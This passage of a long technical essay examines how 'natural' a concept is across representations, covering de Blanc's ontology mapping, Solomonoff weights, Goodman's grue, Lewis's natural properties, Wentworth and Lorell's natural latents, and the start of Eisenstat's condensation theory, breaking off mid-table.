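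De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four locations, then discovers that there are five. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step, and it got stuck at several different solutions. The best of ten runs matched the two ends of the new corridor with the two ends of the old one, and split the new middle location almost equally between the two old inner ones. The translated goal was to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

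This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the end. If the agent had wanted to stand at the second location from the left, the same map would give a value of 1 to the second location in the new corridor and about 0.5 to the middle one, making the goal slightly less precise. Translating an inner location into the new model and back also returns the original only about 85% of the time.

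De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and doesn't claim that it works in general. He notes that it would take too much computation for large models, and he leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or actions change, when time steps differ in length, or when the states are continuous. If it did work in general, somebody could point to a concept once, in a model they understood, and use the map to find it in every later model without having to point to it again.

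The criterion also always selects some pair of maps, even when it shouldn't, such as when the old model contained ghosts and the new one has nothing like them. A large remaining divergence might indicate this, but de Blanc gives no threshold above which the agent should conclude that its old concept has no counterpart.

Another difficulty is that two maps can tie. Wentworth points out that people care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet or affect. Suppose the old and new models both include whether such a stranger is happy, but the stranger's happiness never affects an observation, and the happy and unhappy states otherwise behave the same way. A map that swaps the two states then scores as well as one that preserves them. One more bit would be enough to choose between the maps, but the criterion doesn't provide it, and an agent that picked the wrong map would value the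 stranger's misery.

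## Combining many representations into one degree of naturalness

DragonGod measures naturalness "in aggregate", across many representations instead of one. The most direct way to write this down is as a weighted average:

N(c) = Σᵣ w(r) s(c, r).

Here c is the concept, s(c, r) is the simplicity of its embedding in representation r, and the weights w(r) add up to one. Because the best measures of simplicity are costs in bits, it is easier to average the costs and call a concept more natural when the result is lower:

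C(c) = Σᵣ w(r) K(c|r).

In practice, we would have to use a probe's code length as a proxy for K(c|r), the length of the shortest reading rule. Someone who cares about ease of pointing could use the pointing cost instead.

### Weights that favour inefficiency

DragonGod's footnote describes weights "inversely proportional" to efficiency, but DragonGod presumably meant inversely proportional to the data, time and storage a representation needs. Taken literally, the footnote would give a simulation of every molecule in a forest more weight than a model that stores trees.

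The literal version also fails mathematically. Anyone can add any number of useless bits to a code, so if longer codes weigh more, the total weight is infinite and no average exists. Weights of 1/length have a milder form of the same problem. Padded versions of a four-bit code have lengths 4, 5, 6 and so on, and the sum 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + … grows without limit. Halving the weight for every extra bit solves this, since 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 + … is 1/8.

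### Five answers for one concept

The three codes for the small world of animals and tools show how much these choices matter. With weights of 2^−length, the factored, raw and scrambled codes (4, 6 and 4 bits long) get 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9 of the weight. Their rules for reading the topic take 2, 2.58 and 13.65 bits, so the mean cost is

4/9 × 2 + 1/9 × 2.58 + 4/9 × 13.65 ≈ 7.2 bits.

Other choices give other results:

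| Weights | Kind of average | Cost of "topic" |
|---|---|---|
| 2^−length | Mean cost | 7.2 bits |
| 1/length | Mean cost | 6.5 bits |
| Length (the literal footnote) | Mean cost | 5.6 bits |
| 2^−length | Mean of 2^−cost, converted back to bits | 2.9 bits |
| 2^−length | Median cost | 2.6 bits |

Read literally, the footnote makes the topic look more natural than either sensible weighting does, because the raw code is wasteful but easy to read.

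The kind of average matters more than the weights. One bad representation can dominate a mean cost, and a representation that lacks the concept makes the mean infinite. The fourth row avoids this by averaging 2^−cost, so a representation without the concept adds zero. This average is the chance of guessing the correct reading rule if somebody picks a representation at random according to the weights and then guesses each rule with probability 2^−cost.

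That average has the opposite weakness. A concept that takes no bits to read in a thousandth of the representations, and is missing from the rest, scores about 10 bits, the same as a concept that takes 10 bits to read in every representation. Since DragonGod asks for a simple embedding in *most* efficient representations, the median is probably the most faithful choice. It is low only if the concept takes few bits to read in representations that hold at least half of the weight.

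### Trillions of scrambled codes

All five results depend on including exactly one scrambled code. Of the 21 trillion four-bit codes, only about 13 billion leave the topic readable at a single position. If we count every code equally and treat those that don't leave the topic readable this way as needing the full list, the mean and median both rise to about 13.6 or 13.7 bits. Even averaging 2^−cost and converting the result back to bits gives 12.1 bits.

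Worse, any arbitrary group of eight outcomes gets exactly the same score as "animals". Such a group includes some tool outcomes and leaves out the same number of animal outcomes. If we take any code where "animals" is easy to read and swap the codewords of those tool outcomes with those of the omitted animal outcomes, we get another of the 21 trillion codes, in which the arbitrary group is just as easy to read. An average that gives equal weight to all codes of the same length therefore doesn't distinguish natural concepts from arbitrary ones of the same size.

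One way to break the tie is to weight each code by its complexity. Suppose the factored code takes 10 bits to describe, and any other code takes 5 bits to indicate that a table follows and 44 bits for the table itself. Each scrambled code then has about half a trillion times less weight than the factored code, but there are so many that together they outweigh it by 32 to 1. The weighted mean cost is therefore almost the same for "animals" (13.3 bits) as for an arbitrary group (13.6 bits). Averaging 2^−cost and converting the result back to bits separates them better, with 7.0 bits for "animals" and 12.1 for the arbitrary group.

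A penalty for computing time has a larger effect, at least in larger worlds. With twenty tokens, the table takes 41 million bits, and reading all of it takes at least as many steps. Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the number of steps, which is about 25 bits for the table but only 5 bits for the factored code if it needs 32 steps. This penalty shifts the balance from 32 to 1 in favour of the tables to about 40,000 to 1 against them. So how natural "animals" is rated depends less on its being a feature of the world than on a penalty for complexity or time, which needs to be justified.

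### Solomonoff's weights

The best-known scheme of this kind comes from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in 1964 to predict sequences of bits by weighting programs according to their length. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the formula for the prior weight of a string b:

λ_U(b) = Σ 2^−ℓ(ρ).

U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The sum covers the minimal programs ρ that make U print a string beginning with b, and ℓ(ρ) is the length of ρ in bits. The sum is roughly the chance that U would print such a string if its program were random bits. A string gets more weight if a short program prints it, and also if many programs do. The mean of 2^−cost has the same structure, with reading rules in place of programs.

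Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains why the exact weights matter little for prediction. The predictor is equivalent to a weighted average of a very broad class of hypotheses. If a hypothesis starts with weight w, the average does at most log₂(1/w) bits worse than that hypothesis in total, on any sequence. A hypothesis with a starting weight of one in a thousand therefore beats the average by at most 10 bits, even after a billion observations.

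Naturalness has no such guarantee. In prediction, new data shift the weight towards the hypotheses that have done well. But the factored and scrambled codes both give every outcome of the small world a probability of 1/16, so no observation can change the relative weights they start with.

The guarantee for Solomonoff's method requires only that every hypothesis has *some* weight, so the method's success doesn't show that short programs deserve more. Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for simplicity adds anything to that guarantee. Favoring short programs in a measure of naturalness therefore requires another argument.

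### The invariance constant

Program length also depends on the programming language. The standard reassurance is the invariance theorem. For any two universal computers U and V of the usual kind, there is a constant b such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + b.

This holds because U can run V's shortest program for x if an interpreter for V's programs is put in front of it. The interpreter is the same for every x, and its length is b. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses Lisp and Python as an example, and remarks that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

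This doesn't help with everyday concepts, because their reading rules are too short. Suppose an interpreter between two languages takes 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, in each direction. Two concepts are then certain to have the same order in both languages only if their rules differ in length by more than 160,000 bits. If the rule for "tree" takes 500 bits in one language and the rule for "tree that a left-handed person has touched on a Tuesday" takes 900, the theorem still allows the order to be reversed in the other language. This is true even if the list of the concept's values covers a billion situations, because the interpreter has to be short compared with the 500-bit rule, not with the list.

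Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two computers and let a sequence grow, the complexities per symbol that they assign to it converge. But for a single fixed sequence, the gap between the two complexities "can be literally anything", because we can always design a computer that has that sequence built in. Likewise, we could build a computer with a very short instruction for "touched by a left-handed person on a Tuesday".

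An agreed standard for what makes a computer natural would help. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) reports that the major problem is how hard it is to define one formally, but argues that the choice of computer matters only for short sequences. It proposes putting existing knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the data so that no sequence is short. For measuring naturalness, this would mean giving every computer the same library before searching for a reading rule. The library would contain descriptions of many programming languages, which should shrink the constants. But because people wrote the library, and it uses the word "tree" many thousands of times, concepts that people already have would get short rules for that reason alone.

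Averaging over computers as well as representations doesn't solve the problem, because the computers then need weights. On the search for natural machines, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) similarly concludes that if some class of universal computers is especially suited to induction, that class must not be able to assign arbitrary weights.

Defenders of Solomonoff's method also reply that the predictions of any two universal computers almost surely converge as data accumulate. Neth accepts this but points out that nobody can run the ideal predictor, and that the approximations people can run need not converge. He uses a construction by Putnam, which takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence in which each new bit is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The sequence is computable, yet the predictor never does better than a coin toss on it and gives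 the whole sequence a probability of zero. A second approximation may give the same sequence a positive probability. The two then disagree about what is possible, and more shared evidence can drive them towards maximal disagreement. Any measure of naturalness that people could calculate would have to rely on approximations like these.

### Green and grue

Philosophers know this dependence on language from a puzzle Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. An emerald is *grue* if it is green and observed before a certain time t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the puzzle is why we should predict that the next one, examined after t, will be green rather than blue.

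Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words a speaker starts with. We define "grue" in terms of green, blue and a time. But let *bleen* mean the reverse, blue if observed before t and otherwise green. For a speaker who starts with "grue" and "bleen", something is green if it is grue and observed before t, or bleen and not observed before t. This definition of "green" is exactly as long as our definition of "grue". Neth makes the same argument about computers. A program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones on an ordinary machine, but longer on a "gruesome" machine with different basic operations.

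DragonGod's efficiency condition seems to offer a solution. A camera can sort green things from blue things without a clock, but it needs one to sort grue things from bleen things. If the optics of emeralds don't change at t, a world model is more efficient when it stores "green", much as an Othello-playing network is more efficient when it stores "mine" and "theirs".

I think this is the best answer available to the proposal, but it has a price.

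It counts physical parts and steps, so it assumes that the vocabulary of physics is the right one for measuring resource use. No observation made before t can show that this vocabulary is better than a grue-like one.

### Lewis's natural properties

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, the philosopher David Lewis held that every set of actual and possible objects has a corresponding property, namely membership of that set. He openly accepted that this produces an excess of properties, like the excess of concepts in the small world, which has 65,536. He therefore needed a way to rank them.

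His ranking starts from *perfectly natural* properties, which together are enough to describe the world completely. One property is more natural than another if its definition in terms of these is shorter and simpler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* gives an example in which adjacency and being charged are perfectly natural. Being next to something charged is then more natural than being next to an uncharged thing that is next to something charged.

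In the formula, Lewis gives one representation all the weight, so averaging is unnecessary, but everyday concepts get a low degree of naturalness. A definition of "tree" in terms of charge and mass would be about as unwieldy as a rule for finding trees among molecules. DragonGod's average can rank "tree" much higher because it also includes efficient models that already store something close to that concept.

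One objection is that somebody has to choose the base language first, and a speaker of grue could choose a different one. Lewis replies that we discover the base language rather than choose it, mainly through physics. Dorr and Hawthorne (2011), in *Natural Properties*, list this among his theses, along with the claim that the laws of nature are the propositions that best combine strength with simplicity, where simplicity is measured in perfectly natural terms. The two theses are hard to apply together because physicists would have to find the natural terms by looking for simple laws, but the simplicity of a law depends on which terms are natural.

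Theodore Sider defends the distinction differently in *crash course naturalness*. He thinks the most compelling reason to accept it is that metaphysics seems unable to do without it, and he gives less weight to intuitions about examples. His argument supports the existence of a privileged base, but it doesn't determine which computer to use for measuring K.

In 1995 Sider objected to Lewis's account on the grounds that properties such as "green" and "grue" may have only infinite definitions in perfectly natural terms, which would make them equally natural. In 2011 he extended naturalness from properties to logical expressions such as "and" and "or". This fills a gap in the definition of length, which depends on the logical vocabulary as well as on the basic properties. Other philosophers reject the whole approach, and Dorr and Hawthorne report in *Naturalness* that some see it as a grave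 turn for the worse in metaphysics.

### Observers with different senses

Even if we could agree on a language, different observers would still store different things. The forum post *Abstractions are not Natural* imagines two systems with the same goals in the same world, one with a colour camera and the other with a black-and-white camera. The first may form a concept of blue, but the second probably won't. The post argues that agreement between minds comes almost entirely from similarities between the minds, and includes an offer to design a system that lacks any abstraction a reader names.

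The combined degree of naturalness depends on the kind of average used. Suppose half the weight belongs to black-and-white observers whose models contain nothing about blue. If L is the number of bits needed to specify "blue" in an observer's model, the mean of L is infinite. Averaging 2^−L instead and converting the result back to bits adds just one bit, or 3.3 bits if nine-tenths of the weight belongs to such observers.

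In a reply to the post, Wentworth said that systems don't need similar senses to converge, although systems with very different senses need greater abilities first. People can't see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, but all became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Similarly, an observer with a black-and-white camera could put a prism in front of the lens and tell blue light from red by where the light lands.

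The post makes a similar case about goals. Two systems play a game on a 6-by-6 pixel board, moving a cursor and flipping pixels between black and white. System A scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. System B scores points for white pixels on the outer rim and black ones in the central 4-by-4 square. If both have to use short programs, A will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B will probably form "rim" and "centre".

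This objection works better against DragonGod's criterion about learning than against the one about embeddings. Both systems track the cursor's position. If A stores it as a row and column, a short rule can identify the rim by checking whether either number is 1 or 6. So A's model contains a simple embedding of B's concept, even if A never uses it. One reader of the post added that if the two systems shared a board, each would have a reason to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves.

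Wentworth doesn't want to rely on similar goals either. He says that one of the clearest ways to falsify the natural abstraction hypothesis would be to find that systems with different goals or constraints don't converge, provided that their situation rewards general abilities and they attain them. A capable system could avoid natural abstractions by simulating everything at the quantum level, but this would take exponentially more computing power. It could also use concepts that don't fit the world, but then it would make mistakes. He argues that reasoning correctly with little computing power requires natural abstractions, though a weaker system may use only some of them.

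This reply is testable only if researchers can measure a system's ability without checking for the concept. If they exclude every system that lacks the concept as not capable enough, all the remaining systems will have it. They would have to rank the systems by ability, for instance by how well they predict new observations, before looking for the concept.

### Which representations to count

*Abstractions are not Natural* considers limiting the hypothesis to systems with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, but raises the worry that this comes close to saying that identical systems form identical abstractions. Alex Altair suggested measuring the similarity instead. Perhaps small changes in a system's goals change its abstractions only slightly, and only enormous changes produce very different ones. For the average, this would mean choosing a reference system and reporting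 how quickly a concept's cost rises as the systems become less similar to that reference.

Another option is to count every representation whose total description length is close to the lowest possible. In the small world, the factored code took 10 bits to describe and each scrambled code took 49. A cutoff 20 bits above the lowest excludes all the scrambled codes, but a cutoff 40 bits above it includes them all. There are trillions of them, so most of the representations counted would then lack a simple embedding of the topic. DragonGod's claim about "most efficient representations" is therefore not definitely true or false until someone sets the cutoff.

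The combined degree of naturalness also depends on what counts as a separate representation. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 2,048 neurons has over 10^3,000 times as many orderings as a layer of 1,024, so if each ordering counted separately, the wider networks would determine almost all of the result. It makes more sense to count all the orderings of a network as one representation. It is less clear whether to do the same for networks that differ only in their random starting weights, because they may store a concept differently.

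Researchers can avoid some of these problems by averaging only over systems that exist, such as trained networks and brains. These are also the systems that matter to someone who wants to point to a concept inside a machine. But people built the networks and chose their training data, much of which the networks share, so a low average number of bits may reflect those choices as much as it reflects the world. Researchers should therefore report each result for a specific class of systems, for example that "tree" takes fewer than 500 bits to specify in nine out of ten image networks above a stated accuracy.

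## Natural latents: when one model's concept must exist in another's

Two models can make exactly the same predictions with different latent variables, so in general a model that predicts as well as ours need not contain our concept. If every such model had to contain it, we could call the concept natural without choosing weights for an average.

### Same predictions, different latents

Suppose two psychologists model people's scores on two tests, measured from the average. The first assumes that everyone has a verbal ability, v, and a numerical ability, n, which are independent and follow the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. In this model

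x₁ = 3v + n and x₂ = v + 3n.

The second psychologist also assumes two independent standard normal variables, but calls them general ability, g, and tilt, t:

x₁ = 2√2 g + √2 t and x₂ = 2√2 g − √2 t.

Both models give each score a variance of 10 and the pair a covariance of 6. Those numbers fix the whole distribution, so no amount of test data can distinguish the models. The second pair of latents is the first pair rotated by 45 degrees, since g = (v + n)/√2 and t = (v − n)/√2. Rotating by any other angle gives another model that fits equally well.

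Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that this is an old problem in statistics, and that for linear models it goes away when the latents are not Gaussian. For example, if v and n were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the possible pairs would fill a square. The axes for g and t would run along its diagonals, and someone with the highest possible g would be at a corner, where t has to be zero. So g and t would not be independent, and the second psychologist's model would be wrong.

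This remedy fails when latents can affect the data non-linearly. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are then always infinitely many solutions. For example, a person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height, so a model can use height and this percentile as its independent latents. Another model can use weight and the height percentile among people of the same weight, and both models reproduce the data perfectly.

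Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any two or more independent latents with a probability density, infinitely many reversible functions leave their joint distribution unchanged but make every new latent depend on every old one. One such function converts each latent to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotates the results, and converts them back. A learner that sees only the data can't tell which set of latents produced it.

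Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods meant to give each factor, such as an object's shape or position, its own variable. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They conclude that the task requires extra structure from both the method and the data. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* proposes comparisons between sufficiently diverse classes of observations as one source of this structure. According to the paper, such comparisons can identify hidden concepts without assumptions about what type they are.

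### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latents to explain them. They look for conditions under which Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. They don't try to recover the true latents. The conditions they find combine two properties of a latent, Λ.

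- *Mediation* means that X₁ and X₂ are independent for someone who knows Λ, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy* means that either observable alone determines Λ, so that H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

A natural latent has both properties. Wentworth and Lorell's main example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the exact states of two well-separated chunks. We can work out the temperature almost exactly from either chunk alone. Once we know the temperature, we learn nothing more about one chunk by looking at the molecules in the other.

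In the small world of animals and tools, the topic is also a natural latent, with the three tokens as the observables. Any one word reveals the topic, and the topic accounts for everything the words have in common. Redundancy alone excludes almost every other concept. If the first and second words each determine a concept, then "cat" as the first word must give the same answer as "cat" or "dog" as the second, since either can follow "cat". Only four of the 65,536 concepts pass this test: "animals", "tools", and the trivial concepts that are always true or always false. The arbitrary groups of eight outcomes, which tied with "animals" in an equal-weight average over codes, all fail.

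### Why every mediator contains a redundant latent

The central theorem is that if a latent Λ mediates between the observables X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ′ is redundant over the same observables, then Λ determines Λ′. Roughly, Λ must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and this includes Λ′ because either observable alone determines it.

The small world shows why there can be no exceptions. Suppose Bob's latent mediates between the first two words, and given its value, the topic is "animals" with probability p. The words are independent given the latent, so the first word would indicate animals and the second tools with probability p(1 − p). That never happens in this world, so p must be 0 or 1, which means Bob's latent determines the topic.

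It follows that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. (DragonGod's guess about a minimal model of what different versions of human values have in common is similar.) It is also the largest redundant latent, because it determines all the others. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore carry the same information. Wentworth and Lorell expect this to make natural latents attractive to many kinds of system, though they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem. A system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel has reason to store the smallest mediator, and a system with unreliable inputs has reason to track information it could get from any one of them.

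Natural latents closely parallel causal states, which every optimal predictor's states also determine. But a causal state always exists and need only be a function of the past, while a natural latent between the past and the future must meet the stricter condition of being recoverable from the future as well. The guarantee for natural latents, however, also covers latents that are not functions of the past.

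Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If Alice's latent mediates and is guaranteed to be a function of any mediator Bob could choose, it must be natural. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, which mediates trivially because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. It therefore satisfies redundancy as well as mediation.

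This converse depends on Bob being free to use any model that explains the observables, even a very inefficient one that remembers the temperature of a chunk of gas by copying the whole chunk molecule by molecule. If Bob's model has to be efficient, as DragonGod requires, he might have to store some concepts that are not natural latents. The two conditions are therefore enough to show that a concept is present in every model that explains the observables, but a concept that fails them may still be present in most efficient ones.

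### How much error the theorem allows

Exact natural latents are rare. Chan, Lang and Jenner complained in 2023 that Wentworth's earlier theorems concerned infinite limits, whereas people use most concepts at finite distances, and Wentworth agreed. The newer theorem has an explicit allowance for error:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂.

Here ε_med is I(X₁; X₂|Λ), the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known. The other two errors, ε₁ and ε₂, are H(Λ′|X₁) and H(Λ′|X₂), the bits of uncertainty about Λ′ that remain once X₁ or X₂, respectively, is known.

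To derive the bound, we split what is unknown about Λ′ into what X₁ would reveal and what it would not:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ, X₁).

The last term is at most ε₁. Adding X₂ to Λ′ cannot decrease the other term, and turns it into I(X₂; X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁|Λ, X₂). The first part is ε_med, and the second is at most ε₂ because Λ′ has at most ε₂ bits of entropy given X₂.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent given the bias. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that majority. Using the larger redundancy error twice, they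 conclude that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two errors separate, as they suggest in an exercise, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, which is not far below that bound.

A footnote in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "determines" as nearly zero conditional entropy, and adds that this may or may not mean that some function gives the right value with high probability. It does, because a standard inequality limits the best guess's probability of error to half the remaining entropy in bits. With 0.12 bits left, someone who knows the bias can guess the majority and be wrong at most 6% of the time.

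The proven error bound grows with the number of observables, so it helps to group them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating 1,000 rolls of a loaded die as two sets of 500 rather than as 1,000 observables. Each set gives a good estimate of the die's bias, and the sets are independent given the bias.

### When natural latents exist

Wentworth and Lorell give an exact condition for two observables. Some quantity must be computable from either one, always with the same result, and the observables must be independent given that quantity. The two test scores have no such quantity. Any first score can occur with any second score, so only a constant would always match, and a constant doesn't explain the correlation.

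Three flips of a coin with an unknown bias have no natural latent either, even approximately. A single flip carries at most one bit, so a latent that each flip determined would have to be almost equivalent to the first flip. But the other flips don't determine the first, and they remain dependent on each other once we know it. The bias explains this dependence, but we can't recover it from one flip. If we instead have two sets of 500 flips, we can recover the bias from either set, at least roughly.

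More tests would help the psychologists in the same way. Suppose they give people 1,000 tests that depend on v and n in various proportions, each with some independent noise, and split the tests in half. Either half gives good estimates of both abilities, so the pair (v, n), suitably rounded, is close to a natural latent. But the pair (g, t) carries the same information and is just as natural. Any mediator will nearly determine both v and 3v + 5n, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer "verbal ability" to an arbitrary mixture. Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with many latents that each explain a different part of the data.

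Everyday objects raise a further problem about which parts to use. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work pointed out that you can't tell from a single atom of a dog that it belongs to a dog. The developers of the theory accepted that it is usually too strict to require every part to determine the latent. They would prefer a condition based on random subsets, for instance that 2% of the atoms should be enough to recognise the dog. The obvious version of this condition doesn't work, because a message can be spread over many parts so that any 2% of them are enough to recover it but a single part gives no information about it. Such schemes need enormous parts, so limiting the size of the parts may help, but this is still a conjecture. For general properties of dogs, such as normally having four legs, a simpler solution is to use large random sets of dogs as the observables, since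 any one dog may have only three.

Another line of work relaxes the redundancy condition. For a *stochastic* natural latent, it is enough that one observable adds almost no information about the latent once we know the other, even if the latent isn't a function of either. In one reader's example, the temperature of a room affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, someone who has seen the mirror learns little more about the temperature from their skin, though they still don't know the exact temperature. Researchers can look for such latents in data by searching for three variables where each mediates between the other two. But the guarantee of translation needs the stricter, *deterministic* kind, which in this example would be whether the temperature is above or below the point where both signs change.

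In the exact case, every stochastic natural latent consists of a deterministic one plus irrelevant noise. Whether something similar holds in the approximate case was an open problem with a $500 bounty. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof in August 2025, but one step was invalid and its authors couldn't repair it. They published a new proof in August 2026. A reader then noted that a stronger result, which also requires the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, is false. A stochastic latent can reveal either a useful summary or nothing, chosen at random, which can make its redundancy error as small as we like, and a deterministic latent can't randomize this way. Allowing the deterministic latent to mediate even slightly worse removes this counterexample.

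### Determined but hard to read

When natural latents exist, the theorem puts an upper bound on the conditional entropy H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent). If this entropy is small, some function from Bob's latent to Alice's is nearly always right. DragonGod's proposal also requires this function, the embedding, to be short and quick to compute, and conditional entropy doesn't measure either property.

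Suppose Bob stores the small world's topic encrypted, along with the key. In the simplest version, he tosses a coin, stores the result as one bit, and uses a second bit to record whether the result differs from the topic's bit. The two bits together determine the topic, so its conditional entropy given them is zero, just as if he had stored it unencrypted. But each bit alone carries no information about the topic, and no weighted sum of the two is correlated with it. With a more complex cipher, the conditional entropy would still be zero, but the reading rule would have to include the whole decryption procedure.

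Chan, Lang and Jenner made this objection with an even harder case, a reversible function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The output contains all the information in the input but doesn't help anyone find the input in practice. They argued that when people claim different minds learn the same abstractions, they mean that translating between them is fairly easy, and that this claim can't be expressed in ordinary information theory. Wentworth agreed completely and said he had spent most of the previous month on the problem. The 2025 paper still measures everything in entropy, though. Wentworth and Lorell write that agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, which is hard, so the difficulty of pointing also remains an open question.

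The conditions do limit the embedding's complexity if Bob's model can generate data. Alice can read her latent from X₁ using some rule f, so she can use Bob's model to generate an example of X₁ from his latent and then apply f to it. Any example will give the right answer because Bob's latent determines hers. If we count Bob's generator as part of his representation, the embedding is barely longer than f, and it runs quickly if f and the generator do. This also solves the cipher problem, because a generator that can use the enciphered latent must contain some way to decipher it.

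For the topic, f only has to check whether a word is "cat" or "dog", so the limit is very low. For "tree", f has to recognise trees in raw observations such as photographs, which may take a large neural network. The limit then allows an embedding about as complicated as a tree classifier, which is much more complicated than the single neuron or direction that made "tree" look natural in trained networks. The limit also doesn't apply to models that only classify their inputs and can't generate them.

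Chan, Lang and Jenner raised a separate objection about the choice of variables. If two particles are always both on the left or both on the right of some point, with small independent errors in their positions, then the side they are on is a natural latent over the two positions. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. If the errors are Gaussian and equally large, these two quantities share no information, so the side is no longer a natural latent. Naturalness also depends on the choice of variables in the small world, where we could choose three strange "tokens" that make any group of eight outcomes as natural as "animals".

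Wentworth replied that the local causal structure of the universe gives a strongly preferred way to divide it into variables. He argued that it makes no sense to mix the states of five distant patches of space, since they don't arrive mixed in an agent's senses. We can still describe each patch in different ways, but in his view this freedom doesn't matter for natural abstraction. His critics were tentatively unconvinced. They considered the centre of mass a reasonable variable, and noted that many small local changes of description can add up to one that involves distant variables.

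Even if Wentworth is right about this, his reply doesn't address simplicity. Describing a patch in a different but reversible way leaves every conditional entropy unchanged, so it can't affect which latents are natural. But it can greatly affect how long it takes to read them. A photograph of a patch of forest and an encrypted copy of it contain the same information, but only the photograph allows a reasonably short rule for finding the trees. Wentworth's argument was about which variables to use, and he had already conceded the point about encoding.

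We can't close this gap just by replacing entropy with the usable information of Xu and colleagues, which counts only what a given family of readers can extract. Suppose the readers are linear and each word in the small world has its own neuron. A linear reader can get the topic from either of the first two words, and Bob's two enciphered bits still mediate between those words. But the same reader gets no usable information about the topic from Bob's bits, so the theorem is false for linear readers. A correct version would need a further condition on Bob's model, perhaps that it make its own predictions with readers from the same family.

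## Condensation: efficient organisation and shared concepts

Two natural latents over the same observables carry the same information, but the theorem treats each as an undivided whole, so it gave no reason to prefer "verbal ability" to an arbitrary mixture of verbal and numerical ability. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation divides shared information into pieces according to which observations each piece helps to explain. Eisenstat proves that if two people organise the same information efficiently enough, their pieces will correspond. This is the closest formal counterpart to DragonGod's idea that efficient representations share their concepts, though Eisenstat measures efficiency by how much one has to read to answer a question.

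### Notebooks and tags

Abram Demski's essay *Condensation* explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Clerks answer guests' questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A guest can ask several questions at once, and the clerk then fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of them. The less text these notebooks contain in total, the better.

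Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both rely on differential equations. If the notebook for each subject explains the equations, a guest who asks about both subjects receives the same explanation twice. A separate notebook on differential equations, tagged for both subjects, avoids this repetition. One huge notebook would too, but every guest would then receive everything in it. The best arrangement gives each shared idea its own notebook, tagged for exactly the subjects that use it.

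In the mathematical version, the questions become *given variables*, X₁ to Xₙ, and the notebooks become latent variables. The *scope* of a latent is the set of given variables it contributes to, like the tags on a notebook. The theory merges latents that have the same scope, so each scope has at most one latent. The latents whose scope includes a given variable must together determine that variable. For repeated flips of one biased coin, the bias is a latent with all the flips in its scope, and each flip also has its own latent for whatever the bias doesn't determine.

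Demski prefers to think of the given variables as questions of interest rather than raw observations, because splitting observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them.

### Seven queries

The three-token world of animals and tools is small enough to score completely. With the three tokens as the given variables, there are seven possible queries: one token, any two, or all three. A single token has 2 bits of entropy, a pair has 3 (the topic and two word choices), and all three have 4. No arrangement can answer a query in fewer bits, on average, than the entropy of its tokens.

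The factored code has a topic latent that contributes to all three tokens, and a word-choice latent for each token. The raw code has only a two-bit latent for each token. The scrambled code has a single four-bit latent that contributes to all three tokens, because no part of the codeword is useful without the rest. A fourth code stores the topic as a latent for tokens 2 and 3 only, so token 1 needs its own two-bit latent.

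| Query | Least possible | Factored | Raw | Scrambled | Topic under tokens 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
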